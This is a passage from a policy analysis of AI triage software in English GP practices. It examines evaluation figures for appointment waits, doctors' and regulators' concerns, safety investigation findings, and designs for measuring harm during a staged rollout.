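The fall from 11 days to 3 covers only appointments booked in advance. If everyone who asked for a same-day appointment got one, and everyone else waited the average time, the average wait across all patients would have fallen from about 4.2 days (38% of 11) to 2.4 days (81% of 3). That is a 42% drop, which is still a good result but well short of the advertised 73%.

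Many people who would once have asked to be seen that day now wait a few days. This is a better use of the practice's time if the software correctly identifies who can wait, but anyone it wrongly judges able to wait gets care too late. The reported findings don't include how often patients got worse while waiting.

The figures do include a 70% fall in patients needing a repeat appointment, which comes closer to measuring whether people reached the right place. Longer appointments could also explain the fall, because a GP with 15 minutes can deal with more in one visit.

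Other things probably changed at the practice. It reported 8% more appointments per working day with no extra staff. If all its appointments had become 50% longer, the same staff would have been providing 62% more appointment time (1.5 × 1.08 = 1.62). Perhaps GPs had previously spent hours on triage, or other staff took over many of the shorter appointments. Either would be a benefit of reorganising the practice, but a practice that installs the software and changes nothing else is unlikely to get the same results.

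Unity Insights doesn't sell the tool, so its evaluation is better evidence than a company's own figures. But the evaluation covers only five months at one practice that had chosen the software, apparently without a comparison practice.

### The government's case and its critics

The government's argument starts from rising demand for GPs. In March 2026, Clow told a conference that the NHS can't keep meeting this demand in the old ways because "the money isn't there", according to Pulse's *‘GP in your pocket’ AI function necessary to meet patient demand*. Clow and Hope say that 40% of people who go to a GP or A&E could get suitable care elsewhere. Sending them there would free appointments for people who need a GP more.

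The 40% figure shows the potential gain, but to achieve it the tool must identify which people are in that 40%. A cautious tool won't divert many of them, and Shaw and colleagues note that NHS 111, the national advice line, may over-triage when it has limited information. Making the tool less cautious would probably cause it to miss more of the people who need a GP, as in the psychiatric triage tests.

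Doctors' main objection is about urgent cases. In October 2025 the British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' union, entered a formal dispute with the government over rules on online access to GP practices. It warned that a mix of urgent and non-urgent requests could swamp practices (BMA, *GPs enter dispute with Government over unsafe online access rules*, 2025). A month later the BMA proposed that patients use online tools only for non-urgent problems, and phone or visit for anything needing same-day triage. It also proposed that practices be able to switch the tools off briefly when they can't cope.

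The concern is reasonable, because a clinician may not open an online request for hours. But a rule against urgent requests works only if patients know which problems are urgent, and participants in the Oxford trial often didn't, even with an LLM's help. An automatic tool could help by recognising warning signs at once and telling the person to call an ambulance. The BMA's rule would still make sense as a backup.

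Others doubt the promised savings. Lynn Woolsey of the Royal College of Nursing warned of "overstated, overly optimistic assessments" of what AI can do for productivity, according to The Next Web. The Royal College of General Practitioners argues in *NHS App has a lot of potential* that the NHS needs at least £2 billion for buildings and basic IT, because many GPs still have slow computer systems that can't exchange information properly.

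The Health Foundation, a charity that studies health policy, surveyed 8,000 patients and 2,000 NHS staff and found that 49% would use My NHS GP. Tim Horton, its deputy director of policy, wants a long-term strategy for AI across the NHS and warns that adoption will be piecemeal without one.

Nobody has settled who is responsible when the software is wrong. Shaw and colleagues write that current rules generally make healthcare organisations liable for clinical decisions, but that it is unclear how providers, developers and regulators would share responsibility for a tool that acts alone. For example, patients may blame a practice using Smart Triage for a decision based on rules the practice can't change.

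### What safety investigators found

The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, has already examined online tools in GP practices. Its 2024 report, *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice*, mostly concerns forms that staff read later, although several of the tools also used AI to advise on triage. Investigators visited practices, spoke to software developers and held focus groups with 35 patients.

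They found that the tools had contributed to some safety incidents. In one case, a patient with a history of skin cancer went to the practice worried about a new skin problem, and staff told the patient to fill in an online request. A GP phoned and made a non-urgent referral, which was appropriate for the type of cancer suspected at that point. The problem got worse, and the patient sent a second request that described more alarming symptoms but didn't mention the earlier cancer. Administrative staff assumed that a specialist was already following the patient and marked the request as routine. Two weeks later, a GP suspected a more aggressive cancer and referred the patient urgently. The patient needed complex surgery.

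A tool that could read the patient's records might have caught the omission, which supports the idea behind the Oxford project. Adaptive questions might also have helped. But staff could have made the same assumption after a phone call, and a local investigator blamed several factors, including how the practice had fitted the tool into its other work.

In *General Practitioners*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Kinnock (2024) calls safety incidents with these tools "very rare". Investigators also found few official reports of incidents, but staff at the practices they visited described cases of actual or potential harm and admitted that they didn't always report them. The small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that the tools are safe. Focus groups and visits can't show how often harm occurs, either.

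GPs said that patients using the tools left out symptoms or gave false answers to get the outcome they wanted. Some GPs trusted the information so little that they insisted on speaking to or seeing every patient, which would cancel much of the expected saving. Staff also varied in how well they understood what the AI tools did and how accurate they were, which matters if clinicians are supposed to catch the software's mistakes.

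Investigators also met people who couldn't use the tools. Some couldn't afford a smartphone or internet credit, and others struggled with written English or gave up on a confusing form. Some practices told these patients to ask a relative to fill in the form, which meant disclosing private problems. In several parts of the country, patients believed they could no longer get care from their GP practice if they couldn't use the online route. Some went to an emergency department instead, or went without care.

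NHS England says that patients will still be able to contact their practice in the traditional ways, and Clow and Hope mention help with the app in libraries. In the Oxford project, a trained receptionist will go through the system with people who can't use it. These arrangements are sensible, but the patients in the HSSIB report often could have phoned too and didn't know it.

The investigators recommended that NHS England evaluate the safety risks of online consultation tools. According to HSSIB's *Workforce and patient safety*, NHS England recognised the value of doing so but replied that it "is not funded to undertake such an evaluation directly". It said it would explore ways of getting one started by autumn 2025. Alamoudi and colleagues report that by October 2025 patients in England were sending 8.3 million online requests a month, three times as many as two years earlier.

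### What a staged rollout could measure

Since the tool can't reach everyone at once, NHS England could run a stepped-wedge trial, with practices joining in random order. NICE suggested this design for Limbic Access and Wysa's tool. The trial should compare London practices with each other, because patients and hospitals elsewhere differ.

The most important outcome to count is emergency admissions after the tool has told someone to stay at home. The NHS is unusually well placed to count these because it could link use of its own app to hospital records.

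Researchers are more likely to detect harm if they count emergency admissions among the patients the tool advises to look after themselves, rather than among all patients who use it. Suppose that the tool gives this advice to 20,000 of its first 200,000 patients, that 100 of them would have an emergency admission within a week however good the advice was, and that the tool's mistakes add another 50 (all invented figures). Chance would typically move the 100 up or down by about 10, so a total of 150 would stand out. But if all 200,000 patients have 20,000 emergency admissions in a year, chance would typically move that number by about 140, so the total could look normal despite the 50 admissions the tool caused.

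It is hard to know that 100 is the number to expect. One solution is to have patients at some practices answer the tool's questions while staff triage them as usual, without seeing its recommendation. Researchers could then check what happened to the patients whom the tool would have told to stay at home. At practices where the tool is live, doctors should also review each admission of a patient it told to stay at home, to see whether the patient's answers contained a warning sign that the tool missed.

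Besides under-triage, the trial should count unnecessary A&E visits that the tool recommended, and GP appointments for people it had first sent to a pharmacy. It should also record whether people follow the advice. Only half of NHS 111 callers in London do, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Preparing the NHS for the AI Era*, and more than one in ten callers in England go to A&E after being told to see a GP or look after themselves. If app users behave the same way, better triage will save fewer visits than NHS England hopes.

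*AI triage in general practice*, a study registered with ISRCTN by the University of Manchester, will test whether AI triage of online requests reduces delays for urgent cases, a closer measure of safety than phone queues. It uses an interrupted time series, which compares results after a change with the trend before it. This design is weaker than random assignment, but it is feasible where practices already have the tool.

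Averages could hide poor results for particular groups. Alamoudi and colleagues suggest, as an example, that a gap of more than 5% in sensitivity between groups should trigger a review of the software. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 85%, researchers would need nearly 700 urgent cases in each group. That may be impossible for smaller language groups among the first 200,000 patients, but it should be feasible as the tool spreads, if NHS England records the necessary data from the start.

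People who never open the app won't appear in its data. To learn whether the rollout helps or harms them, researchers would have to follow everyone registered at each practice and compare how long people wait when they phone or walk in. The phone queue at Wealden Ridge would be useful if someone also asked callers whether they got an appointment.
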